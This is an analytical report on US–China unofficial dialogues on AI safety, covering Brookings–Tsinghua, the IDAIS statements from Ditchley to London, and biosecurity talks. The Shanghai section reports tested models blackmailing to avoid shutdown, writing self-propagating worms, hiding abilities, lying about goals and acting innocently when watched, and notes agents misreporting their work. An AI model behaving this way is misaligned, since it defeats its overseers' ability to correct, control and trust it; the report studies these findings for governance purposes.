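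Kahl's reply to Sisson contains similar proposals. He suggests a shared classification of AI failures and incidents, standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects, and an exchange of testing principles and documentation, though not code. He says these would be hard to carry out because outsiders cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, and because the openness needed to reassure a rival could expose weaknesses or help the rival's spies. Sun, a member of the Chinese team, would like crisis channels to include a technical way to verify that a failure was genuine. He adds that there is too little data on real AI failures in military settings to calculate how likely they are. A reporting channel would supply such data, which Sun still lacked after many rounds of the dialogue.

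### Mutual interest, and who attends

R. David Edelman thinks mutual interest, rather than trust, keeps the dialogue going. He appeared with Xiao at a United Nations conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, and told the Brookings podcast there that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. But both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological or cyber attacks, and both fear an accidental war. Deniability also helps. The advantage he claims for Track II over official talks is more time, not better access, because serving officials cannot spend a hundred hours on a single topic.

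His argument explains well why people kept coming through two changes of US president, but less well why anyone would report a failure. Both countries would like to hear about each other's failures, but the one that reports a failure bears the embarrassment and the security risk. Deniability removes neither, and it makes the report easier to dismiss. A shared interest in avoiding accidental war might be enough to prompt a report in an emergency, when staying silent looks more dangerous than confessing, but probably not for the ordinary failures that engineers learn from.

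Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, write that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI work in foreign policy or the military, and that few technical experts or industry representatives take part. Sun is himself a member of the Tsinghua team. He and Xu Yanzi argue that scientists and company staff would turn the conversation towards practical problems such as benchmarks and testing protocols.

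The Chinese team list of April 2024 names 17 people, most of them scholars of international relations and security, along with two retired senior colonels. Only one runs a university laboratory, which works on human–computer interaction, and none is listed as working for an AI company. The list also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", who might include engineers. More than 40 people from the two teams attended the 2026 Munich round.

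Meserole is a partial exception on the American side. By January 2025 he had become executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up to work on safety, and he said he had taken part in the dialogue's rounds so far. He is therefore better placed than most participants to hear about a failure at one of those companies, but he may not be able to repeat it to a Chinese delegation.

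Security specialists were a reasonable choice for a dialogue about autonomous weapons and nuclear command because they know how armies make decisions and whom to brief. The unnamed official in the Thailand dialogue assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. The weakness of relying on security specialists became more serious as the agenda moved towards loss of control, because the people with direct knowledge of that subject mostly work for companies.

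### What has demonstrably passed between the two sides

Definitions have. Anyone can put the two glossaries side by side and learn something about how the other country will understand a warning.

Participants have also used the dialogue to share general knowledge about how AI fails. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thinks the most valuable ones explained how the team understood AI's "failure modes". If Americans believe that the Chinese do not know how unreliable these systems are, they may expect China to deploy them recklessly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. The memos gave participants an answer to this argument for cutting corners. They were closer to the American speech about coded locks than to a report from inside a weapons laboratory. Because the memos remain private, outsiders cannot check how much of the content was new to the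 readers. The later papers on military AI are public, but they contain frameworks and proposals rather than new test results.

There is less evidence about test methods. The Dubai round included an exercise on inconsistent behaviour by AI systems, but Kahl's paper describes the exchange of testing principles as something still to explore. The Thailand group did more work on testing, but it is unclear who organised the group, so that work cannot be credited to Brookings and Tsinghua.

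Neither institution's published accounts describe a participant revealing an undisclosed failure of a frontier model or sending an urgent warning. This doesn't prove that it never happened, because the dialogue's rules would keep a private tip confidential. But the Dubai and Munich rounds were three months apart, which is too long to hold an urgent warning.

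## The first IDAIS statements: Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, 2023–2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began with computer scientists, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams consist mostly of security specialists. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the technology company Baidu. It took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The group met again in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists later meetings in Shanghai (2025) and London (2026).

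FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, organised the Ditchley meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The organisers aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide, who had studied Chinese AI policy, and Conor McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The forum started as a project inside FAR.AI and had become independent by May 2025, when *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that FAR.AI's chief executive had joined the forum's board.

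The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the IDAIS website, so no developer can use its funding to keep an embarrassing subject off the agenda. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended two grants to the forum worth $1,167,513. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $580,000 for the forum and $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, both from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $450,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million, though some of the money probably paid for the forum's other work. A sceptical official could object that some donors already fear an AI catastrophe. Tallinn also funds PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

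### How a statement comes about

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, co-hosted the two-day Beijing meeting in March 2024. On the first day, the participants discussed their research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice that September, participants spent the first half of a three-day meeting on a new statement and then discussed it with policy experts, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance.

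The organisers' accounts leave out who writes the first draft and how the group settles disagreements. The one trace of the process is a version of the Venice proposals that Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, reproduced in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, publishes the magazine. The sentence on incident reporting matches the final text, but the wording differs in a few other places. In the *Noema* version, new funds for safety research should eventually reach a third of all spending on AI research and development, where the final text has "a significant fraction". The magazine probably printed a late draft, and somebody may have objected to the number.

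### From Ditchley to five red lines

The Ditchley statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called for coordinated global action but dealt largely with what each government should do at home. The signatories wanted mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, "track AI incidents" and require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. The signatories asked for red lines, though they did not yet propose what these should be, and for the ability to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

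The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the English version, AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses 将, "will". The more important difference here is that the Chinese version uses 事故, a word closer to "accidents", for the incidents that governments should track. An English speaker could easily call an agent's escape from a test an incident even if it did no damage, but a Chinese official might not consider it a 事故.

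Five months later the Beijing signatories named their red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
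- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should add substantially to anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be capable of launching cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** No system should be capable of consistently misleading its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

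The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, whether or not it has done it. A company could therefore discover in a test, without any accident, that its model had crossed one of these lines. It would have to report the test result and how it ran the test.

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are also open to interpretation. If an agent broke into a bank's servers and engineers cut it off before any money moved, one government might say it had crossed the cyberattack line because it was evidently able to do serious damage. Another might say it had not, because no such damage occurred. Other developers would want to know about the break-in either way.

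The signatories called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They thought developers should have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted countries to make access to their markets conditional on an international audit of each other's rules.

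### The Venice plan for reporting incidents

In Venice the participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals, the first of which is for emergency preparedness agreements. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would commit to model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.

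The second proposal would require a developer whose model exceeded specified thresholds to produce a "safety case" before deploying it. The signatories defined this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Early-warning thresholds would mark the level of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line and would therefore need much closer scrutiny. The third proposal is for research on ways to check safety claims, so that states could eventually verify each other's claims about their models.

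The emergency agreements come closest to a channel for news of model failures. Each state would create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. A new international body would bring these authorities together, and they would write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. The signatories wanted developers to run tests, accept audits and submit safety cases. They also seem to have expected a developer to report incidents to its own government's authority, and that authority to inform the others, but they did not explicitly require either step.

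Incident reporting is also less prominent in the details than in the headline. The international body would ensure that states adopted a minimal set of measures, such as registration, disclosure and tripwires. Incident reporting comes three sentences later, as something that "experts and safety authorities should establish", which leaves the design of the system to a later group.

The Venice text leaves the later group a lot to decide. It does not define an incident, set a threshold for a severe one, set a deadline, or list what a report should contain or who may see it. It mentions "centralized AI incident tracking databases" without specifying who would run them or whether each country would have its own. These databases appear among the measures for monitoring models after release, so it is unclear whether a failure inside a laboratory would count.

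Suppose a company in Beijing finds, a week before releasing a model, that the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The engineers retrain it and release it on time. They might reasonably think they had fixed a bug, and tell nobody. Even if they told the Chinese authority, the Venice plan would not require the authority to pass the news on. An American company and authority could do the same. Yet developers in both countries would have good reason to check their own models for that failure.

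Secrecy is another difficulty. A New York Times report, reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*, said the group wanted governments to communicate about risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors. That condition is sensible, since companies would be unlikely to cooperate without it, but it would often rule out the most useful details, such as how a model got round a particular safeguard. The signatories hoped that researchers could develop privacy-preserving verification methods. These might confirm that a company had run a test and reported the result honestly, but competitors could not learn from them alone what to fix.

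Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who took part, asked the Times "who are you going to call?" if somebody detected models that were starting to improve themselves. The Venice plan would provide a contact once every important state had set up an authority. Judging by the Asia Society's analysis, the United States still had no clear candidate for that authority in 2026.

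### Which developers signed, and which officials listened

None of the Ditchley signatories is listed as an employee of a company building frontier models, although Zhang had run Baidu. In Beijing, AI Safety in China counted 24 experts who signed. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, a smaller Chinese company. No counterpart from an American developer signed.

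Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who also held a post at New York University, signed the Venice statement. So did Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and two scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At least one person from an American frontier developer and one from a Chinese developer therefore endorsed the same proposals on incident reporting. Either might have known of failures that the other's company had not seen. But there is no public evidence that they shared such information, and their employers' confidentiality rules presumably applied in Venice too.

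No signatory of the three statements was listed as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. However, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing without signing. Leading AI companies had also been meeting Chinese experts privately, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets.

Gardels thinks the scientists' independence matters most. He argues that money and national rivalry have put AI in the hands of the least cautious, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral authority to resist. This is a good argument for having professors write red lines, but a weaker one for relying on them to pass on news of failures, which company staff usually hear first.

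The meetings were better placed to reach the Chinese government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Several other Chinese signatories came from leading research institutes, some of which receive state money and advise the government, according to the Times report. The officials who met the scientists in Beijing heard about the proposed red lines and discussed existential risk and the need for international cooperation. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says they "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name the officials or describe anything they agreed to do, and the enthusiasm may have been politeness to a visiting Turing Award winner. As far as anyone has reported, the officials received only a proposal and an argument for it.

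The published accounts of the three meetings describe no similar session with American officials. Policymakers attended the Venice meeting, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and a serving official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the statement. But a participant would have had to take any warning to Washington afterwards.

### Where the wording went

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, made the clearest later use of the Beijing meeting's five red lines. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, it urged governments to agree on concrete red lines and cited those five as a source of inspiration. The proposal had reached an intergovernmental summit within about two months, but through an organisation that already worked on AI safety and had no power to adopt it.

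Ya-Qin Zhang went much further in the organisers' announcement of the Venice statement, saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when they drew up policies and regulations. He is well connected and may know of cases that are not public, but he is also one of the four founders and did not name any policy. His remark is weak evidence that the statements influenced Chinese documents, but it is a reason to look for such influence.

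The use of "red lines" elsewhere is weak evidence of the Beijing statement's influence. Chinese officials have long used the phrase for limits such as the minimum area of farmland. According to Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*, government advisers who called for AI red lines at the Boao Forum, a conference in Hainan, were worried about jobs and data security, neither of which is among the statement's five red lines. A regulation that required "explicit human approval and assistance" before a model could copy itself would be stronger evidence.

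A 2025 public appeal for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 is more closely related to the IDAIS statements. More than 200 prominent people signed it, and its supporters included Bengio, Russell and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, all IDAIS signatories. According to *Global call for AI red lines*, the appeal suggested autonomous replication as one possible prohibition but did not commit to specific lines. The overlap in names makes some IDAIS influence likely, but it shows only that the same scientists took their case to a larger audience, not that any government adopted it.

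The documented influence is that of company policies on the Venice statement. Its signatories wrote that their early-warning thresholds built on "responsible scaling policies", in which developers voluntarily commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Any company that later adopted similar thresholds may have taken them from an earlier company policy without having read the Venice statement. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 also resembles part of the Venice plan, but aviation regulators and nuclear operators have reported incidents for decades, so officials could have thought of it without IDAIS.

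### Are the statements too vague to matter?

Futurism complained that the Venice statement was strong on what needed to be done but "relatively vague" about the risks. That seems a little unfair, since the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines. Vagueness about remedies is the bigger problem. Almost anyone can support incident reporting while nobody has defined an incident, and two governments could endorse the Venice plan and still disagree about whether the first case counts as one.

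Signing also required little of most signatories, who were academics proposing duties for companies and governments. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance were exceptions. The Beijing statement asks AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, which would be very expensive for either company. But both signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their companies.

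The best reply is that rivals need common categories before they can exchange reports. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that dialogue between scientists can make the subject less political and advance a shared understanding of the science. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* draws a similar lesson from climate change, where a shared scientific understanding was an important first step towards collective action. Without common categories, rivals can use the same term for different things, as the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries do with "loss of control".

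This reply is right about a duty to report. If two governments promise to notify each other of certain events, they have to define those events, and it is better to argue about the definition beforehand. The reply is less convincing for a voluntary warning, because a researcher can call a colleague in another country and describe what happened without first agreeing on a category. The researcher needs to know about the failure, have permission to discuss it and have a colleague who will take the call. Regular meetings may help with finding such a colleague, but a consensus statement does not help the researcher learn of the failure or get permission to discuss it.

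In 2024, the categories were still incomplete, even as a basis for a duty to report. The Beijing signatories had named five dangers and the Venice signatories had outlined institutions that might monitor them, but neither group had published a worked example of an event that would have to be reported. In Shanghai the following year, IDAIS participants cited examples of deceptive behaviour that could be used to test the categories.

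## The IDAIS meetings in Shanghai and London: from principles to evidence of failure, 2025–2026

The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 and dealt mainly with deception by AI systems. Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but the Shanghai participants wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the main change, since much of the rest echoes the previous statements. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

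According to the organisers' summary on the IDAIS website, the statement includes "several examples and case studies" of such behaviour. Nothing else these dialogues have published comes as close to an exchange of information about model failures. Its value as news depends on whether the participants knew something that outsiders did not. The summary does not list the examples, but they seem to have been selected from published research, since it describes them as part of an "increasing body of evidence" and does not claim that any participant disclosed a new finding.

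### Failures that were already public

Suitable cases were easy to find by July 2025. Two months earlier, the American developer Anthropic had reported on safety tests of its newest model, Claude Opus 4. CFR's *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* describes one test in which the model learned that it faced shutdown and tried to blackmail its creator over an extramarital affair. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricating legal documents and leaving hidden notes for its successors. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the American AI safety nonprofit MIRI, adds that an early version lied about its goals and hid what it could do. CFR also mentions a test of sixteen other models. Tests across many models matter here because companies are more interested in a fault that many models share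 than in one found only in a rival's product.

The Shanghai participants may have chosen other cases, but these show how such findings usually become public. Evaluators found the behaviour and the developer published it, so people could learn of it without a dialogue. The failure also occurred in testing and harmed no one, which is the kind of event the Venice plan for incident reporting might have missed.

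The same cases do not fit neatly under the red lines IDAIS participants drew in Beijing in 2024. A model that hides its abilities comes close to the line on deception, but testers caught this one, so it had not consistently misled its designers. Trying to write a worm seems to breach the lines on replication and cyberattacks, but those lines concern what a model is able to do, and the attempt may fail. The blackmail is the hardest to classify, though it might count as power seeking if staying switched on is a form of power.

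The Shanghai wording addresses this better because it adds "propensity" (what a model tends to do) to "capability". The signatories also asked for red lines on actions an AI system must never take. An action is easier to report than an ability, since it usually leaves a record, but it may be harder to test for in advance. MIRI cites research from 2025 in which models recognised they were being tested and behaved innocently to pass.

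The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, was the participant most likely to have brought any new results. The World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main AI event, opened in Shanghai the day after the meeting ended. There the laboratory presented a framework for managing severe AI risks, written with Concordia AI, and a technical report on tests of 18 leading models. According to Concordia AI, the testers looked for dangers including strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually fell with newer models.

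The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended the IDAIS meeting, and two of the laboratory's scientists signed the statement, so other participants may well have heard some of these results early. But the laboratory was about to publish them, so those participants would have heard them only days before everyone else.

A published report can also include details that a consensus statement lacks. In later tests, for example, false material making up only 1–5% of a model's data could make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A developer can act on that finding by checking its own data. It is much harder for an engineer to act on the sentence that some systems already undermine their creators' control.

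### Who signed, and what they asked for

The organisers list 32 signatories, about half of them from Chinese institutions. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), an article on a Chinese web portal, puts the number of experts at more than 20, perhaps because it leaves out the organisers' staff. The signatories included people much closer to frontier models than most members of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the company that had published the blackmail test, signed again. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese large-model start-up StepFun, also signed, as did Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and was an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. The list still included nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

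Two other signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, may matter more for what happened afterwards. They work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that plays a large part in testing AI systems, setting standards and advising the government. CAICT also collects voluntary safety commitments from Chinese companies. If an example from the statement persuaded Wei that Chinese evaluators should test for deception, he was well placed to suggest it to them, whereas a computer science professor would first have had to find someone like him.

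CAICT's publications give little sign that this happened. CAICT released a new version of the companies' commitments at WAIC, days after the IDAIS meeting, with 22 signatories instead of 17. The companies now promised to take part in international dialogues on AI safety, share good practice in identifying and assessing risks, and prevent risks in "frontier fields". The text did not define those risks, and it dropped an earlier reference to AI agents. According to Concordia AI, the companies' accounts of how they keep the commitments remained fairly generic. CAICT had probably finished the new text before the IDAIS meeting ended, so a later revision would be a fairer test of any influence.

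The signatories made three requests. The first was that developers be required to give safety assurances based on rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. NetEase's account of this request includes third-party assessment, risk disclosure and the ability to cut a system's power at any time. The second was for verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The third was for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

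In the organisers' summary, none of these requests would oblige one country to tell another about a failure. The Venice signatories had at least sketched such a duty. The Shanghai participants had better evidence that models fail, but they seem to have done less work on how to report failures. This may be because the meeting was about models deceiving their developers, who would have to detect the deception before they could report it.

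### What officials and executives heard

After their technical discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies. The Beijing participants had done much the same in 2024, but this time the audience also received a list of things AI systems had already done. An executive could ask the company's engineers whether its own model would do these things, which is more useful than asking whether the company supports red lines.

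As before, the organisers did not name the officials or report what they said. More is known about Geoffrey Hinton's meetings on the same trip. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, met the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, Chen Jining, shortly before WAIC. Chen is one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Andrew Yao, Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Craig Mundie (an adviser to Microsoft) also attended. During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

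This was very good access for a group of scientists, since few serving foreign officials could count on a conversation about AI risk with a Politburo member. The official summaries record Chen's remark that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety" and Hinton's that AI must remain under human control, but they do not specify which risks were discussed or mention any particular model or test. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, which he spoke about at length in public that week.

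Chinese leaders also had their own advisers. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told WAIC that systems in charge of their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI had not seen him speak publicly about such risks before. Nobody has said where he got the idea, and he may have reached it without IDAIS.

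At the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping himself said that, with AI advancing so fast, China and other countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this among other remarks as evidence that China wants to coordinate. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by a Stanford University project, is more cautious. It identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether he means what the Shanghai signatories meant. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech leaned towards a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. The best hint that Xi meant something narrower is his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk could be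 a flaw in the model itself.

So it would be rash to credit IDAIS with the speech. A Chinese regulation or official test that named deception of developers as a danger and described it in the statement's terms would be stronger evidence of influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, claims more broadly that unofficial statements, including those from Ditchley and Beijing, informed later talks between governments. That is plausible but too general to check easily.

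### What the discussion added to publication

Specialists probably already knew what was in the Shanghai statement, but it still seems to me useful for officials, who do not read every paper on AI safety. A short list of cases that 32 people have agreed on is a reasonable guide to what deserves attention.

A short list tends to favour striking cases such as blackmail. MIRI also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 complaint that AI systems regularly oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This sloppiness is less striking, but a developer that relies on AI agents to test other AI agents might have more to fear from it.

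The Chinese signatures probably added more than the selection did. Most of the well-known evidence came from American companies and Western evaluators, which gives Chinese officials some reason to distrust it. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, explains this distrust in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. When the words for a real risk also serve to justify shutting out a competitor, Dong finds it "difficult to tell one purpose from the other". Warnings about deceptive models look less like an American manoeuvre when Yao and two CAICT staff have endorsed them.

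Local pride may also have played a part. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* presented the "Shanghai Consensus" as the first global call to keep AI under human control, which overlooks the three earlier IDAIS statements. Yao also praised Shanghai as a place to work on AI safety governance. If the city wants to host such work, it has a reason to keep inviting the scientists, whether or not it agrees with their warnings.

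There is no public evidence that anyone has shared an unpublished finding about a frontier model at an IDAIS meeting. It could have happened privately, since Bowman and Zhu were in a position to know things about their companies' models that outsiders did not, and the four-day meeting gave participants time to talk. The organisers also keep in touch between meetings. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum's head, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to a safety seminar at Tsinghua University, where it met Yao and his colleagues. Such contacts make it easier to give a discreet warning, but an employee would still need the company's permission.

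At WAIC, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop that dealt more directly with urgent warnings, "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI", with Tsinghua's CISS, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and others. Industry participants attended, and the Chatham House rule applied. WAIC also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed a global framework for "threat information sharing", but the plan was issued in the conference's name and did not identify any government body to carry it out.

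### The London warning

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, co-hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. It was still the most recent in June, when Tsinghua University counted five meetings. The participants shifted their focus from models deceiving their developers to people misusing models, particularly for cyberattacks.

Their declaration appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that, on current trends, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level abilities to mount cyberattacks within the next year. Their reasons were that frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Attacks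 that shut down hospitals, water supplies or air traffic control would therefore come within reach of far more people.

Rivals can discuss misuse more easily than misalignment. If a criminal gang uses an American model to attack a hospital in Wuhan, both governments can treat the gang as the enemy. The signatories appealed to this shared interest when they asked states to recognise a "common threat" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility. Hecker and Hu Side had a similar shared interest when they discussed North Korea.

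The advantage is only partial. To explain how the gang got what it wanted, the American company might have to say which of its safeguards failed. The signatories called current safeguards "far from adequate".

The declaration covers information sharing in one short paragraph. It recommends that governments and industry build ways to share "threat indicators" so that they can detect and disrupt misuse together. In cybersecurity, these are traces that help others recognise an attack, such as malicious code or the internet address the attack came from. The signatories considered arrangements between the leading AI countries essential and welcomed cooperation between developers and police bodies such as Interpol.

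The London scheme is more practical than the Venice plan, because security teams already know how to exchange indicators and can do it without revealing much about a model. It is also narrower, because an indicator exists only once someone has prepared or launched an attack. A model that conceals its abilities in a private test leaves no trace in anyone else's network, so the scheme would not cover most of the failures that worried the Shanghai participants. The heading of the paragraph that sets out the scheme also mentions mechanisms for disclosing vulnerabilities, but the text below it does not describe any.

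The declaration's signatories wanted developers to give "validated defenders" early access to powerful models, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. If an American model discovers a hole in a browser that banks in New York and Shanghai both use, the New York bank may get an early warning. The declaration leaves open whether a Chinese bank could count as a validated defender, who would decide, and whether an American company would risk warning it. That omission could matter a great deal, because an attacker who broke into the Shanghai bank might cause losses well beyond China.

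The signatories also asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact to enforce this because they thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot recall. Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so this request would probably affect them more. The demands for identity checks and user monitoring would have more effect on American companies, which keep most of their best models closed.

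### Checking the forecast

The London forecast covers the year ending in April 2027, so it is too early to say whether it is right. It will be hard to judge even then, because the signatories did not specify which state-level abilities they meant, and someone may have access to an ability without using it. Their second prediction, that AI-enabled cyberattacks are likely to cause significant damage within the same year, is easier to test.

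Even the meaning of "minimal capacity" varies. The official Chinese translation has 资源极为有限, "extremely limited resources", while Tsinghua University's English report on the meeting has "minimal technical capacity". A rich criminal gang with no skilled hackers would meet the second description but not the first. The stakes also differ between the English version, which has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", and the Chinese, which has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a slip, but the text was meant to give two governments the same warning, and the mismatch suggests that the bilingual statements need more checking than they get.

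Little evidence has appeared since April. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a useful baseline in a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. His agency dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. States were therefore still the main threat when the scientists met in London. The figures do not contradict the forecast, because nearly all of that year came before the meeting and because they measure who attacked, not how capable the attackers were. The forecast would look more plausible if the share linked to states fell sharply in the following year while the total rose.

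The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of the warning. But the agents had a leading developer's resources, so the case is weak evidence about what a lone attacker with few skills can do.

Governments were moving in a similar direction by the summer. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), reproduced by Jiemian, warned in July of potential threats to critical infrastructure from frontier AI and called for risk warning and emergency response systems. It came three months after the London declaration, which may have influenced it, but companies and security agencies had been giving similar warnings, and the published diplomatic documents do not credit the scientists.

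### The biological half of the declaration

The London signatories expected biological misuse to follow the same pattern more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Controlled studies had found that models gave substantial help with virology protocols, beyond what people could get from the internet alone. By mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is much less than helping them make a weapon.

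The signatories asked developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, especially for open-weight models, and to restrict the most hazardous capabilities to vetted researchers. They said governments should develop their own ability to test whether a model helps people misuse biology, and should get early access to the most worrying systems, so that companies do not make these judgements alone. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, coordinated between countries.

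Like the cyber warning, the declaration gives conclusions without naming the models or experiments behind them. A sceptical official might reasonably want more evidence, but in biology the details that would convince the official could also help someone cause an epidemic. The signatories cautioned that even defensive research should avoid advancing offensive capabilities.

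## The biosecurity dialogues and information too dangerous to share

The scientists who met in London in 2026 gave no experimental details in their warning about biology. People who run biosecurity dialogues have to decide at every meeting how much detail is safe to share.

### The Beijing dialogue of November 2025

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) have run a Track II dialogue on biosecurity since April 2024. More than 20 American and Chinese experts attended the first round online and spent part of it defining key terms, according to NTI (2024). The second round, held online in January 2025, covered screening orders for synthetic DNA and safeguards for AI tools used in biology, according to NTI (2025). The third took place in Beijing that November, with participants from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. NTI names only the two co-chairs,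 Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA.

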